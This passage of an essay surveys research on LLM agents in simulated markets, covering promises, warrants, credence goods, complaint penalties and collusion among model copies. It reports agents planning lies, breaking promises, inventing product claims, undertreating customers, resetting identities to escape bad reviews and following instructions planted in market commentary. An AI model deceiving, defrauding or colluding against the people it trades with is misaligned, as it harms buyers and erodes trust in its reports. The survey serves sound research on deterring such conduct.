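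The models were less likely to break a promise when doing so would harm the group. They did so in 38% of those cases, compared with 73% of cases where breaking the promise would benefit the model without harming the group. Another model rated the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises and found that most showed little or no awareness of breaking one. This is weak evidence that the models were unaware of it, because the instructions had asked for only brief reasoning.

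*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a second experiment by the same lead researchers, let models make their own promises. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of each game. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. The researchers counted a planned lie if the agent's plan differed from its announcement and it followed the plan. They counted a change of mind if its plan matched its announcement but its action didn't.

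In the games with the most broken promises, more than 90% of the breaches were planned. GPT-5.2 was an exception in a game where one player must volunteer to take a loss for everyone. It planned only 4.5% of its breaches there, so it mostly seems to have changed its plan after hearing the others. The private plans are only text that the models wrote, and may not reveal what caused their actions. The instructions also asked each agent separately what it would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

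Farrell and Rabin's tests help explain why the same model keeps its promises in one game and breaks them in another. In the "weakest link" game, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so an agent has good reason to keep its promise if the others believe and match it. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every promise in this game, and GPT-5.2 broke 15%. In the "diner's dilemma", five diners split a bill equally, and each does better by ordering the expensive dish whatever the others do. A promise to order the cheap dish fails both tests, and GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its promises in this game.

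Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, broke 98% of its promises in the same game, but in the opposite direction. Its agents announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, which left all five better off than if they had kept their word. A high rate of broken promises therefore does not always indicate exploitation.

### Whether talk helps agents cooperate

Talk did lead to exploitation in groups that mixed models. One Llama agent dining with four Claude agents earned an average of $0.02 a round, while each Claude agent earned $2.62. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the Claude agents said they would, but they ordered the expensive one. If Llama had ignored them and always ordered the expensive dish, it would have earned about $2.00 a round. The gap lasted all ten rounds, and Llama did slightly worse when it spoke last, after hearing everyone else.

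Claude and GPT-5.2 didn't exploit each other. In the first round, both usually announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth, both announced the expensive dish and ordered it. Their ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, although their earnings didn't rise. The agents had stopped making false promises but had not learned to cooperate, a distinction that a researcher could miss by looking only at the ratings.

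The evidence that talk can help comes from much smaller models. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of agents play four games for ten rounds, with or without each agent sending a one-sentence message before every round. Messages raised the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game. One game was a stag hunt, so Farrell and Rabin's guess that talk would help the players holds for these agents, at least when they play repeatedly.

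However, without messages, two of the four models switched actions in nearly every round, even in a game where cooperating is best whatever the other player does. Part of the improvement may therefore come from messages stopping this switching rather than increasing trust between the agents. More capable models may not switch like this, and so could gain less from messages.

Agents that can talk may also cooperate at someone else's expense. In the auction experiments described earlier, sellers used messages to propose minimum prices. If talk helps sellers keep such agreements, they become more trustworthy to one another, but their customers pay more.

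## What deters deception where reputation is not enough?

Bad ratings and broken promises may hurt a seller later, but cheating still earns $2 more than honesty in the current sale. Institutions can change the payoffs of that sale by making a false claim expensive, or they can prevent the seller from making it. These measures can deter even a seller that is about to leave the market or change its name.

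### Signals and price premiums

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how an act can be informative when words can't be trusted, provided the act is harder for a dishonest agent than for an honest one. In his example, if studying is easier for able people, a degree can be worth the effort for them but not for others. Employers then learn something about ability from the degree, even if the course taught nothing useful.

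In a single round of the seller-and-buyer game, a seller cannot signal honesty just by spending money. Suppose sellers could pay for an expensive shopfront before trading. If the buyer trusts the seller, a cheat earns $6 and an honest seller earns $4, so any cost that deters the cheat also deters the honest seller. The shopfront is more informative if customers return. Over ten rounds, an honest seller earns $40, while a seller that cheats immediately earns $6 and loses its customer. A $10 shopfront would therefore deter the immediate cheat but not the honest seller, though it would also fail to deter a seller that plans nine honest sales and one dishonest one.

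Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, argued that a high price can itself keep a seller honest, because a seller that cheats forfeits the profit on future sales. Suppose the buyer never returns after a deception. If *p* is the price of a high-quality unit, honesty pays when

(*p* − 4)/(1 − δ) ≥ *p* − 2, which means *p* ≥ 2 + 2/δ.

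When δ is 0.9, a price of $4.22, 22 cents above the cost of production, is enough to deter cheating. When δ is 1/3, the price has to be $8, and when δ is 0.2, it has to be $12, the full value of the unit to the buyer. A buyer should therefore be suspicious of a low price. For example, if δ is 0.5, a seller offering high quality for $5 would do better by cheating.

### Staking money on a claim

Premiums and shopfronts deter cheating only if the seller expects to keep trading. A warrant can deter even a seller who doesn't, because it is a sum that the seller stakes on a claim and forfeits if a buyer's challenge shows the claim to be false. In TruthMarketTwin, a seller can stake $8 on a claim that a product is high quality. A buyer pays $1 to challenge the claim and receives the stake if the challenge succeeds.

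| Seller delivers, after claiming high quality | Buyer challenges? | Seller's payoff | Buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | No | 4 | 4 |
| High quality | Yes | 4 | 3 |
| Low quality | No | 6 | −4 |
| Low quality | Yes | −2 | 3 |

If buyers challenge a false claim with probability *q*, deception earns 6 − 8*q* dollars on average. Honesty earns $4, so it is at least as profitable once *q* reaches 1/4. Lei and colleagues derive the same threshold. More generally, to deter deception, the stake multiplied by the chance of a challenge must be at least the $2 gained by cheating. If buyers challenged only one false claim in ten, the stake would have to be at least $20.

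The threat of a challenge is believable because a buyer that received a low-quality unit gains $7 by challenging. Even a buyer unsure of the quality should challenge if it sees more than a one-in-eight chance of deception. The seller could try to buy the victim's silence, as it can with ratings, but the buyer would want at least $7, and paying that would leave the seller with a $1 loss on the sale.

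A warrant is a costly signal because an honest seller gets its stake back, while a cheat expects to lose it. The signal works as well in the tenth round as in the first, and a cheat can't recover its stake by taking a new name. But warrants are voluntary, so the buyer must also refuse claims of high quality that come without one. Otherwise a cheat can make those claims without offering a warrant.

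Stakes also tie up money. Sellers in TruthMarketTwin have $18 a round, enough to make four high-quality units and earn $16. If the stakes had to come out of the same $18, a seller could make and warrant only one high-quality unit. With the remaining $6, it could make three low-quality units and sell them honestly, for a total profit of $7. Making nine low-quality units instead would earn $9. A market that requires large stakes may therefore need someone to lend to small sellers.

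### Warrants among GPT-4o sellers

Lei and colleagues compared markets with ratings alone and markets with both ratings and warrants, running each five times. The table shows averages per run for all ten sellers and ten buyers.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Honest high-quality units sold | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Honest low-quality units sold | 95.2 | 83.0 |
| Low-quality units sold as high quality | 45.8 | 14.0 |
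| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

The number of deceptive sales fell by more than two-thirds, a drop unlikely to be due to chance even with so few runs. Buyers' gains nearly doubled, but about $594 of the $709 increase came from extra high-quality units sold honestly rather than from less deception. According to Lei and colleagues, warrants also reduced cheating in an earlier experiment with LLM sellers and human buyers.

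However, the threat of losing a stake may not be what made the sellers more honest. The totals in the table equal what the agents would have earned if no seller had forfeited a stake. If buyers had successfully challenged all 14 deceptive sales, sellers would have lost another $112. Either the false claims carried no warrant, buyers failed to challenge them, or the totals leave out the stakes.

Buyers again bought every unit on sale, so a profit-maximising seller that knew this would never have offered a warrant, as Lei and colleagues acknowledge. The sellers may have expected buyers to prefer warranted goods. They may also have become more careful because their instructions now described a penalty for misleading advertising. A researcher could test this by cutting the stake to $1 and leaving the other instructions unchanged. Cheating would then earn at least $5 even if buyers challenged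 every false claim, so continued honesty would suggest that the stake was not the reason.

Lei and colleagues also asked sellers in the ratings-only market about five weaknesses of rating systems. Two of these, exploiting the final round and building up ratings for later use, were mentioned above. On the other three, 63.4% of sellers said they would reset their identity to escape bad reviews, 43.4% planned to exploit buyers' lack of information at the start, and 16.2% planned to cheat while ratings were delayed.

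These answers are weak evidence of what sellers would do unprompted. Each question described an opportunity and offered taking it as one of two options. In the question about identities, every seller read that it had many bad reviews because of its "past fraudulent behavior", whether or not it had cheated anyone. The question about building up ratings was whether the seller would cut its prices, which the platform didn't allow. Sellers did reset their identities 10.6 times per run, so the plans weren't pure invention, but the answers can't show how common such plans were.

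In further runs, the researchers put messages about financial trouble into the sellers' communication channel. With ratings alone, there were 7.4 deceptive sales after a message about rising platform fees, 9.6 after one about an overdue loan and 9.8 after one about a price war. Warrants lowered deceptive sales to 0 after the fees message and 1.0 after the loan message, but only to 8.0 after the price war message, a drop well within the variation between runs.

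Lei and colleagues suggest that warrants failed in the price war because lower profit margins make honesty less attractive. But the platform kept prices at $8 and $3, so margins never changed. The sellers were reacting to a story about competitors' prices, and a seller that calculated its profits would have ignored the story.

A bigger puzzle is that all three ratings-only figures are about 80% below the 45.8 deceptive sales in the main comparison, although financial pressure should if anything encourage cheating. Introducing the messages therefore coincided with a larger drop in deception than introducing warrants did. The sellers in these runs could also talk to one another, while those in the main comparison apparently could not, though the paper's descriptions conflict. Researchers should be cautious about the size of the warrant effect until they know why deception fell so much. GPT-4o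 also dates from 2024, and newer models may respond to warrants differently.

### When the buyer can't judge what it bought

A buyer can't challenge a false claim if it never discovers the truth. Economists call products and services credence goods when buyers can't tell, even afterwards, whether they got what they needed. Car repairs and medical treatment are standard examples. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, distinguish three ways for an expert to cheat: undertreatment, which leaves the problem unsolved; overtreatment, which solves it at needless expense; and overcharging, which means billing for work the expert didn't do. They mention a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family.

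In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1 agents trade in a market of this kind. Four experts compete for four consumers, each of whom is equally likely to have a big or a small problem. A cheap treatment costs the expert $2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs $6 and solves either kind. A solved problem is worth $10 to the consumer, and a consumer who stays out of the market gets $1.60.

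Each expert posts a price for each treatment. In a free market, a selfish expert always provides the cheap treatment and charges the higher price, so a consumer expects only a 50% chance of a cure and should pay no more than $3.40. Two rules can improve this outcome.

- **Verifiability** means that the consumer can check which treatment it received, so the expert has to charge the price of that treatment. If the two prices are $3 and $7, the expert earns $1 either way and has no reason to choose the wrong one. A consumer should therefore look for equal markups, not just low prices.
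- **Liability** means that the expert has to solve the problem. It can still charge the higher price for the cheap treatment, but the consumer knows this and compares experts by their higher price alone.

In theory, either rule doubles the total gains in this market, from $12 a round to $24.

Dulleck and colleagues had earlier tested both rules on 936 people. Liability made the market much more efficient, while verifiability had at best a minor effect. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but sellers who were not liable still often provided too little treatment.

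Liability also worked among the GPT-5.1 agents. Erlei and Meub ran 50 single-round markets for each combination of rules and instructions. With liability, every consumer bought. Experts given no objective charged about $8 for either treatment, well above the $5 that theory predicts, so they kept most of the gains. In the free market, consumers almost never bought unless the researchers had told the experts to maximise the two sides' combined payoff.

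With verifiability, consumers paid attention to the wrong feature of the prices. Experts with no stated objective charged about $4 and $7, which gave them a larger markup on the cheap treatment. Every consumer bought, although one that expected the cheap treatment every time would have done better not to. Experts told to maximise their own payoff charged about $5 and $9, an equal markup on both treatments, and no consumer bought. These consumers were right to be wary, because the experts planned widespread fraud even though the equal markup gave them nothing to gain from it. The theory assumes that experts in that position will be honest.

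Erlei and Meub then had the same agents trade for 16 rounds, without testing liability again. In half of these markets, consumers could recognise experts they had used before. Erlei and Meub call this reputation, but there were no public ratings, so each consumer knew only its own experience. The table compares the experts with no stated objective with the people in Dulleck and colleagues' competitive markets. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the market achieved.

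| Market | Big problems undertreated: people | Big problems undertreated: GPT-5.1 | Efficiency: people | Efficiency: GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, anonymous experts | 73% | 100% | 13% | 47% |
| Free, recognisable experts | 64% | 87% | 14% | 78% |
| Verifiable, anonymous experts | 53% | 100% | 34% | 9% |
| Verifiable, recognisable experts | 36% | 99% | 46% | 50% |

The efficiency figures are safest to compare within a column, because human sellers also received $1.60 for staying out of the market, which changes the scale. Verifiability reduced undertreatment and raised efficiency among people, but among the agents it did not reduce undertreatment, and efficiency fell. Agent buyers bought when prices were low and kept buying from experts that cheated them, so the experts had little reason to stop cheating.

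Recognisable names had no consistent effect either. When experts had no stated objective, consumers together earned $184 over the 16 rounds of a free market if they could recognise experts and $103 if they couldn't. When experts had instructions to maximise their own payoff, consumers earned $55 if they could recognise them and $160 if they couldn't. The consumers would have earned $102 by staying out of the market.

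Instructions mattered far more than either of these conditions. Experts told to care only about fairness between themselves and the consumer undertreated less than 5% of big problems in every version of the 16-round market. They also earned more than experts with no stated objective where treatment was verifiable ($0.85 against $0.69 a round with anonymous experts), but less in the free market. This suggests that verifiability could give operators a financial reason to deploy honest agents, even if it doesn't make a dishonest agent behave better.

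Consumers would benefit even more if they could see the expert's instructions to its program. Erlei's *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) considers consumers who know that an expert's program maximises the combined payoff of expert and consumer. They can predict that it won't undertreat them, because undertreatment always lowers that total. The disclosure is only as reliable as the proof that the program follows those instructions, and consumers can't get that proof by asking the program.

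### Penalties that rely on complaints

Many online platforms can see which sellers attract complaints but can't establish which ones lied. Some complaints are mistaken, so a penalty harsh enough to deter dishonest sellers may also hurt honest ones. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* proposes a rule for this situation and tests it on LLM merchants that write listings for products from real catalogues. The merchants see only some of a product's true features and can invent others, such as "organic" or "clinically tested".

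If *r* is a seller's reputation, between 0 and 1, and *D* is the share of its customers who complain, the penalty is

*c*(1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*).

The number *c* sets the overall severity of the penalty. The allowance *τ*, about 7.5% in the experiments, is slightly above the rate of mistaken complaints, so an honest seller normally incurs no penalty. The term *λr* makes the penalty harsher for sellers with good reputations, because buyers examine their claims less closely and the same lie produces fewer complaints. With *λ* at 3.6, the penalty for excess complaints is 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with none.

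The allowance protected honest sellers, who kept all their sales, compared with 89% under the same rule without the allowance and 91% under a constant penalty. But the platform needs a good estimate of the rate of mistaken complaints. It bases this estimate on the sellers with the fewest complaints, so the estimate will be wrong if too many sellers lie.

The penalty alone barely changed how much the merchants lied. It protected buyers mainly by reducing the sales of merchants with bad reputations. Merchants became more honest only when they also received a note after their rating fell, telling them to reconsider what might have caused the fall. When they kept the note in memory, the share of added claims that were false fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A generic note sent at the same times had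 no such effect.

The paper concludes that the merchants were honest out of self-interest. That is plausible, but the experiment never gave the specific note to merchants whose ratings were safe, so the note alone might have had the same effect. A real platform also can't edit the instructions of another company's agent, so it would have to send the note as a notice and hope the agent follows it.

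Merchants could try to keep their lying just within the allowance. When the four models tested, all older, were told to try this, they lied far too much and were penalised. A merchant that calculated exactly could do a small amount of undetected harm, and more if mistaken complaints were common.

### A judge who keeps the records

A market can make reputation work among strangers without informing every trader about every past trade. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models a judge who keeps records for merchants at the medieval Champagne fairs. Merchants there often promised goods for later delivery, and the judge could not seize the property of a merchant who cheated and went home.

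In this model, a merchant pays the judge before a deal to ask whether the other party has cheated and failed to pay compensation. Only a merchant who has asked can later bring a dispute to the judge. If the judge finds for the victim and the cheat doesn't pay, other merchants find out when they ask the judge, and refuse to trade with the cheat.

We can adapt this to the seller-and-buyer game. Suppose the seller meets a new buyer every round, and every buyer asks the judge first. Complaining costs a deceived buyer $1, and the judge awards it $5, enough to cover that cost and its $4 loss. A seller that refuses to pay can't sell high quality again, so it pays if

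4δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 5, which means δ ≥ 5/9.

Cheating and then paying the award would leave the seller with $1 instead of $4, so it is honest. With an award of $8, δ would have to be at least 2/3. A judge without police can't enforce an award larger than the seller's future business is worth. A warrant doesn't have this problem, because the seller hands over the money before the sale.

Buyers have reason to pay for the judge's information because a seller could safely cheat a buyer that hadn't asked for it. Asking is therefore worth up to $4, the gain from an honest sale. Each buyer's payment also helps maintain a record that protects later buyers. Milgrom and colleagues show that the system works if the costs of asking, giving evidence and settling disputes are low enough relative to the profits from trade. For software agents, looking up a record should cost almost nothing, though proving what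 happened may still be expensive. The record is useless against sellers that can freely change their names.

Historians have challenged the model's account of the Champagne fairs. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, find that public institutions, not private judges, enforced contracts there. A review of the model, Truth on the Market's *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, adds that some researchers doubt the "law merchant" existed as a legal code. The model still shows how a record-keeper without police powers could support honest trade, but the fairs are poor evidence that one ever did so on this scale.

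### Who checks, who pays and who complains falsely

TruthMarketTwin's software decides challenges using the true quality of every unit, so it never makes a mistake. A real judge sometimes will. If the judge upholds a false challenge with probability *e*, a buyer gains from challenging an honest seller whenever 8*e* is greater than the $1 fee. So if the judge upholds more than one false challenge in eight, every buyer should challenge every sale.

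If they do, an honest seller earns 4 − 8*e* and a cheat earns 6 − 8*d*. Honesty is at least as profitable as cheating only if *d* − *e* ≥ 1/4, which means the judge must uphold justified challenges at least 25 percentage points more often than false ones. A higher fee can discourage false challenges without stopping justified ones. If *d* is 0.9 and *e* is 0.2, any fee between $1.60 and $7.20 does this.

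When buyers can't recognise deception, someone else has to look for it. With a stake of $8, randomly inspecting a quarter of all sales would be enough to keep sellers honest. An honest high-quality sale creates $6 more than a low-quality one, so the market as a whole would benefit if each inspection cost less than $24. The platform could recover the expense through its commission. Larger stakes would allow fewer inspections, but would tie up more of the sellers' money and make each wrong decision costlier.

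Some false claims are easier to check before the sale. *BazaarBench* (2026) describes a second-hand market run by LLM agents, some of which were instructed to make money by listing things they didn't own and overstating the condition of goods. One version of the platform blocks any listing whose title doesn't match the seller's inventory, while others only record the mismatch. A title check can catch listings for goods the seller doesn't own, but it can't catch a seller who describes a scratched screen as undamaged.

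Those who check for deception also have their own interests. A platform that earns commission may be slow to act against a popular seller, while one that keeps forfeited stakes gains by ruling against honest sellers. Milgrom and colleagues consider a judge who threatens to ruin honest merchants' reputations unless they pay bribes. They show that the system can survive some such threats, but don't claim to cover every form of extortion. Paying the stake to the buyer, as TruthMarketTwin does, at least removes the judge's direct reason to find sellers guilty.

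## Do models of rational players fit language-model agents?

The thresholds calculated so far assume a player that has fixed preferences, counts later losses as its own, remembers what happened and revises its beliefs as evidence comes in. People meet these conditions only roughly, and LLM agents sometimes fail to meet them in ways that people don't.

### What is the agent trying to maximise?

Simulations usually tell agents to maximise money, but developers have also trained the underlying models to be honest. We can represent both by subtracting *k* dollars from an agent's payoff whenever it deceives someone. The seller in the seller-and-buyer game then gets 4 from an honest sale and 6 − *k* from cheating, so it is honest even in a single sale if *k* is at least 2. A smaller *k* still lowers the minimum δ that keeps a seller honest when cheating would lose it the customer. If *k* is 1,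 that minimum falls from 1/3 to 1/5.

This repair works only if *k* is stable. A researcher could measure *k* by raising the gain from cheating until the agent cheats, then use that value to predict its behavior elsewhere. I expect many such predictions to fail. Claude Opus 5.5 refused every cartel but lied to suppliers, so it would need a large *k* for joining cartels and a small *k* for lying. If *k* changes with every act and phrasing, the theory can describe anything an agent does but predicts very little.

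Small changes in a prompt's wording can have large effects on whether models cooperate. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play a single-round prisoner's dilemma. All but GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The researchers then gave each model a score for its similarity to the other player, and six of the nine always cooperated when the score was 100%. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt presented the score as a measure of difference instead of similarity. Three cooperated in some cases even when the prompt said the score was unavailable, which told them almost nothing about the other player.

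The names of the options also affect what language models choose, although standard game theory treats them as irrelevant. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models to name something, such as a letter or a city, and rewarded them for matching another copy's answer. Copies matched 72% of the time on average, whereas two players choosing letters at random would match about 4% of the time. Giving the models different personas lowered the rate. Sensitivity to names is useful in this game, but it also means that renaming a strategy may change what agents do even when the payoffs stay the same.

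### Who bears the punishment, and who remembers the offence?

A person who cheats a customer later loses that customer's business, but if an operator replaces a model after it cheats, the successor inherits the bad reputation. The theory that future losses deter cheating can still apply if the agent's goal is the success of the business. A seller told to maximise the final bank balance has reason to keep customers, whichever model is running by then. A researcher could test this by telling a seller that another model will take over after the current sale. If the seller then starts cheating, it was counting only outcomes from its own time running the business.

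Memory matters less than one might expect on the buyer's side. Suppose a deceived buyer stops buying, but in each later round has a chance *f* of losing its record of the deception and trusting the seller again. Honesty pays when

δ(1 − *f*) ≥ 1/3.

If δ is 0.9, even a buyer that loses the record half the time deters cheating.

Trading doesn't normally change an agent's underlying model, so a lesson lasts only while it remains in the agent's notes or context window. A seller that forgets its punishment is harder to reform, but not learning from experience can also be an advantage. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw from a mutual fund. Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error, learned from defaults to withdraw even from sound funds. LLM investors, which did not learn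 from past payoffs, never withdrew from sound funds.

### How well do agents read a record?

In reputation models, buyers must infer a seller's type from its past behaviour. Behavioural game theory, which adapts the standard models to how people actually play, offers a related test. In its level-*k* models, a level-0 player follows a simple rule without thinking about anyone else. A level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. If a level-0 water seller charges the agreed $2.15, a level-1 seller charges $2.14 and a level-2 seller charges $2.13. GPT-5.6 Sol cut its price as a level-1 player would.

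Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, built games in which each level of reasoning leads to a different move, so a player's move reveals its level. They tested four recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. When the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, the models generally replied at the right level, up to ten steps. Their accuracy fell sharply when they had to infer the opponent's level from 30 of its past moves.

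The models' replies generally suited their beliefs, and the errors came from reasoning the wrong number of steps. A buyer agent could similarly respond correctly to a known cheat but fail to recognise one from its sales record. This might be why buyers in the simulated used-car market made so little use of ratings.

### Choice with errors

Behavioural models also allow for mistakes, and assume that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. The usual formula is the logit choice rule, which gives the probability of choosing action *a* as

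P(*a*) = exp(β*u*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β*u*(*b*)),

where *u* is the expected payoff and the sum covers all available actions *b*. When β is 0 the player chooses at random, and as β grows it nearly always picks the best action.

Suppose β is 1 and the seller always claims high quality. If the buyer is certain to buy, the seller is honest with probability exp(4)/(exp(4) + exp(6)), or 12%. But the buyer also makes mistakes, and each side responds to how the other behaves. If *h* is the chance that the seller is honest and *b* the chance that the buyer buys, then

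*h* = 1/(1 + exp(2*b*)) and *b* = 1/(1 + exp(4 − 8*h*)).

Both equations hold when *h* is about 37% and *b* about 26%. Economists call this a quantal response equilibrium. It produces some honesty and some apparent trust in a single round, without any reputation or conscience. If β rises to 5, the buyer buys only 3% of the time, yet the seller's honesty rises to 42%, because with so few sales it hardly matters what the seller does. The buyer's conduct is therefore a better guide than the seller's honesty to how carefully the players are choosing.

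This formula fits people much better than it fits language models, whose departures from equilibrium are evidently not just small, random mistakes. Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, collected 201,600 one-round decisions from six versions of GPT-5 in twelve two-player games. The logit model's average misfit, where zero is perfect, was 0.009 for human players and 0.243 for pairs of language models, even with β fitted separately for each pair and game. Part of the gap may arise because the human figures pool many people, which smooths out individual quirks. Some GPT-5 pairings did play the exact Nash equilibrium 98–99% of the time in one game.

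### Which models spread

Evolutionary game theory drops the assumption that agents reason about payoffs at all. Strategies that earn more become more common, because others copy them. If *x*ᵢ is the share of agents using strategy *i*, *f*ᵢ is what that strategy earns and *f̄* is the average, the replicator equation gives the rate of change as

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*).

In a version with separate generations, each generation multiplies the ratio between two strategies' shares by the ratio of their earnings. In the ten-round game where buyers switch to low-quality goods after a deception, a seller that is always honest earns $40, and one that cheats immediately earns $15. If only 10% of sellers are honest at first, 68% are honest after three generations. Sellers that cheat only in the last round earn $42, so they would eventually replace the honest ones, but starting from 1% they would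 need about 94 generations to reach half the market. Where buyers buy everything, as in TruthMarketTwin, sellers that cheat earn 6 for every 4 that honest sellers earn. Honest sellers that start with 90% of the market are then a minority within six generations.

Users and developers could drive this process by adopting or imitating models that make money. But a model comes with all its traits. If businesses choose GPT-6 Astra because it made the most in the vending simulation, its apparent honesty towards suppliers will spread along with its business skills. If the top earner had been a liar, lying would have spread just as easily, whether or not it contributed to the profits. Selection is also slow when owners can't tell that another model would do better. In Project Deal, participants with weaker agents mostly didn't notice their disadvantage.

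### Following a familiar story

Language models learned from text that includes many accounts of price wars, cartels and buyers who bargain hard. An agent that proposes a price floor may be repeating a pattern from such accounts without working out whether the floor will be profitable.

There is good evidence that models recall well-known games. Zhang and Sarkar cite work in which performance dropped sharply when researchers replaced named games with randomly generated payoffs. In another study they cite, models kept playing the textbook strategy after a change in payoffs moved the equilibrium. But recall can't explain everything. In one of Zhang and Sarkar's own games, the correct moves at successive levels run 20, 17, 14, 11 and then jump to 18, so neither a remembered answer nor a simple pattern would have been enough to get them all right.

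A change to the water market could show whether agents are imitating stories about cartels or calculating payoffs. Suppose a kiosk on the same street sells unlimited water at $2.00, and all the agents know it. Agents that keep to a $2.15 price floor will then sell nothing. An agent that still proposes the floor is imitating, while one that drops the idea until the kiosk closes is responding to payoffs, even if it first learned about cartels from fiction.

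### When the traders are copies

Copies of one model often make the same choice even without an incentive to. When Ballestero and colleagues rewarded copies for giving different answers, the copies still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people. Telling a model that it faced an identical copy changed its reasoning but had little effect on the results.

Sellers running on the same model could settle on the same high price without any agreement or threat. A researcher could test this by placing copies of the model in separate but identical markets. If copies that never interact charge the same price, then matching prices among copies that do interact are weak evidence of collusion.

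An agent might also reason that a copy of itself will probably make the same choice, so its own cooperation makes the copy's cooperation more likely. Philosophers dispute whether this is a good reason to cooperate, since one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. Kundu and colleagues turn the idea into an equilibrium concept, in which *b* is the chance that the other player changes strategy whenever the agent does. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, an agent that abandons mutual cooperation expects a payoff of 5 − 4*b* instead of 3, so cooperation is stable if *b* is at least 1/2. In their experiments, six models cooperated fully once the similarity score reached somewhere between 60% and 80%, while GPT-5.4 mini always defected.

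The same reasoning would hardly stop the water sellers from undercutting each other. If two competitors match a cut from $2.15 to $2.14 with probability *b*, and otherwise stay at $2.15, undercutting is unprofitable only when *b* exceeds 99%, because a cut that everyone matches costs the seller only one cent per unit. The three sellers in that game were also different models.

Copies weaken reputation systems too, because their opinions are not independent. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of forecasters using the same model. The number of independent forecasters that *N* correlated ones are worth is

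*N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation, so ten copies are worth about 1.4. Forecasters from different model families had a correlation of 0.40, which makes ten of them worth 2.2. If product ratings are similarly correlated, ten good reviews from copies of one buyer deserve little more weight than one.

In financial markets, the concern is that many agents will buy or sell together. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured the part of seven models' trading that the gap between an asset's price and its true value did not explain. If this part has variance σ² for each agent, its average over *N* agents has variance

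(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

Adding agents shrinks the first term but not the second. Ross and colleagues estimated that even an unlimited number of agents would remove only about half the variance. More capable models were more alike, though this finding is based on just seven models, compared in 21 pairs.

Similarity among agents wasn't always harmful. In simulated markets, replacing random traders with LLM agents brought prices closer to true values. But pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline when every agent read commentary that falsely described the asset as overvalued. The commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower value, so the errors may have come as much from agents following instructions as from their similarity.

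The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, is studying the problem with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, using a simulated market in which LLM agents and rule-based programs manage portfolios. *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026) aims to find conditions that strengthen or weaken correlated decisions. The comparison with rule-based programs is important because traders that share a simple rule can also rush to sell together. BIS has promised a proof of concept and a report, so the project doesn't yet show how strong the effect is. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) raised the possibility of market-wide limits or kill switches for faulty trading agents.

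Agents running the same model don't always make the same choice, however. In the mutual fund simulation, Anand and colleagues gave identical LLM investors the same instructions, but the investors formed different beliefs about one another when the fund was neither strong nor weak, a range in which theory allows either a general withdrawal or none at all. Different models can diverge even more. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports a two-week contest in which Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt. Copies of a model seem most likely to choose alike when one option stands out, either because it has the highest payoff or because it is the most obvious.

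### Programs that read each other

Programs, unlike human traders, can show each other exactly how they will decide. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how this could produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Each player submits a program that reads the other's code, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. If both submit this program, each gets 3, and a player that switches to any other program gets at most 1. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines such a situation, in which neither player gains by replacing its program, as a program equilibrium.

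In the seller-and-buyer game, only the seller can cheat, so only the buyer needs to check the other's program. If the buyer can verify that the seller's program always ships what it advertises, buying is safe, and each earns 4 even with no record of past dealings and no prospect of future ones.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that exact matching is fragile, since one extra space in the code would end cooperation. In later designs, each program tries to prove what the other will do, or simulates it. Two programs that simulate each other could go on forever, so at each step there is a small chance that the program cooperates without simulating further. If that chance is 5%, the chain stops after about twenty steps on average. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) provides computer-checked proofs of what happens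 when any two of eight such programs meet. People wrote some of the proofs and an LLM agent wrote others.

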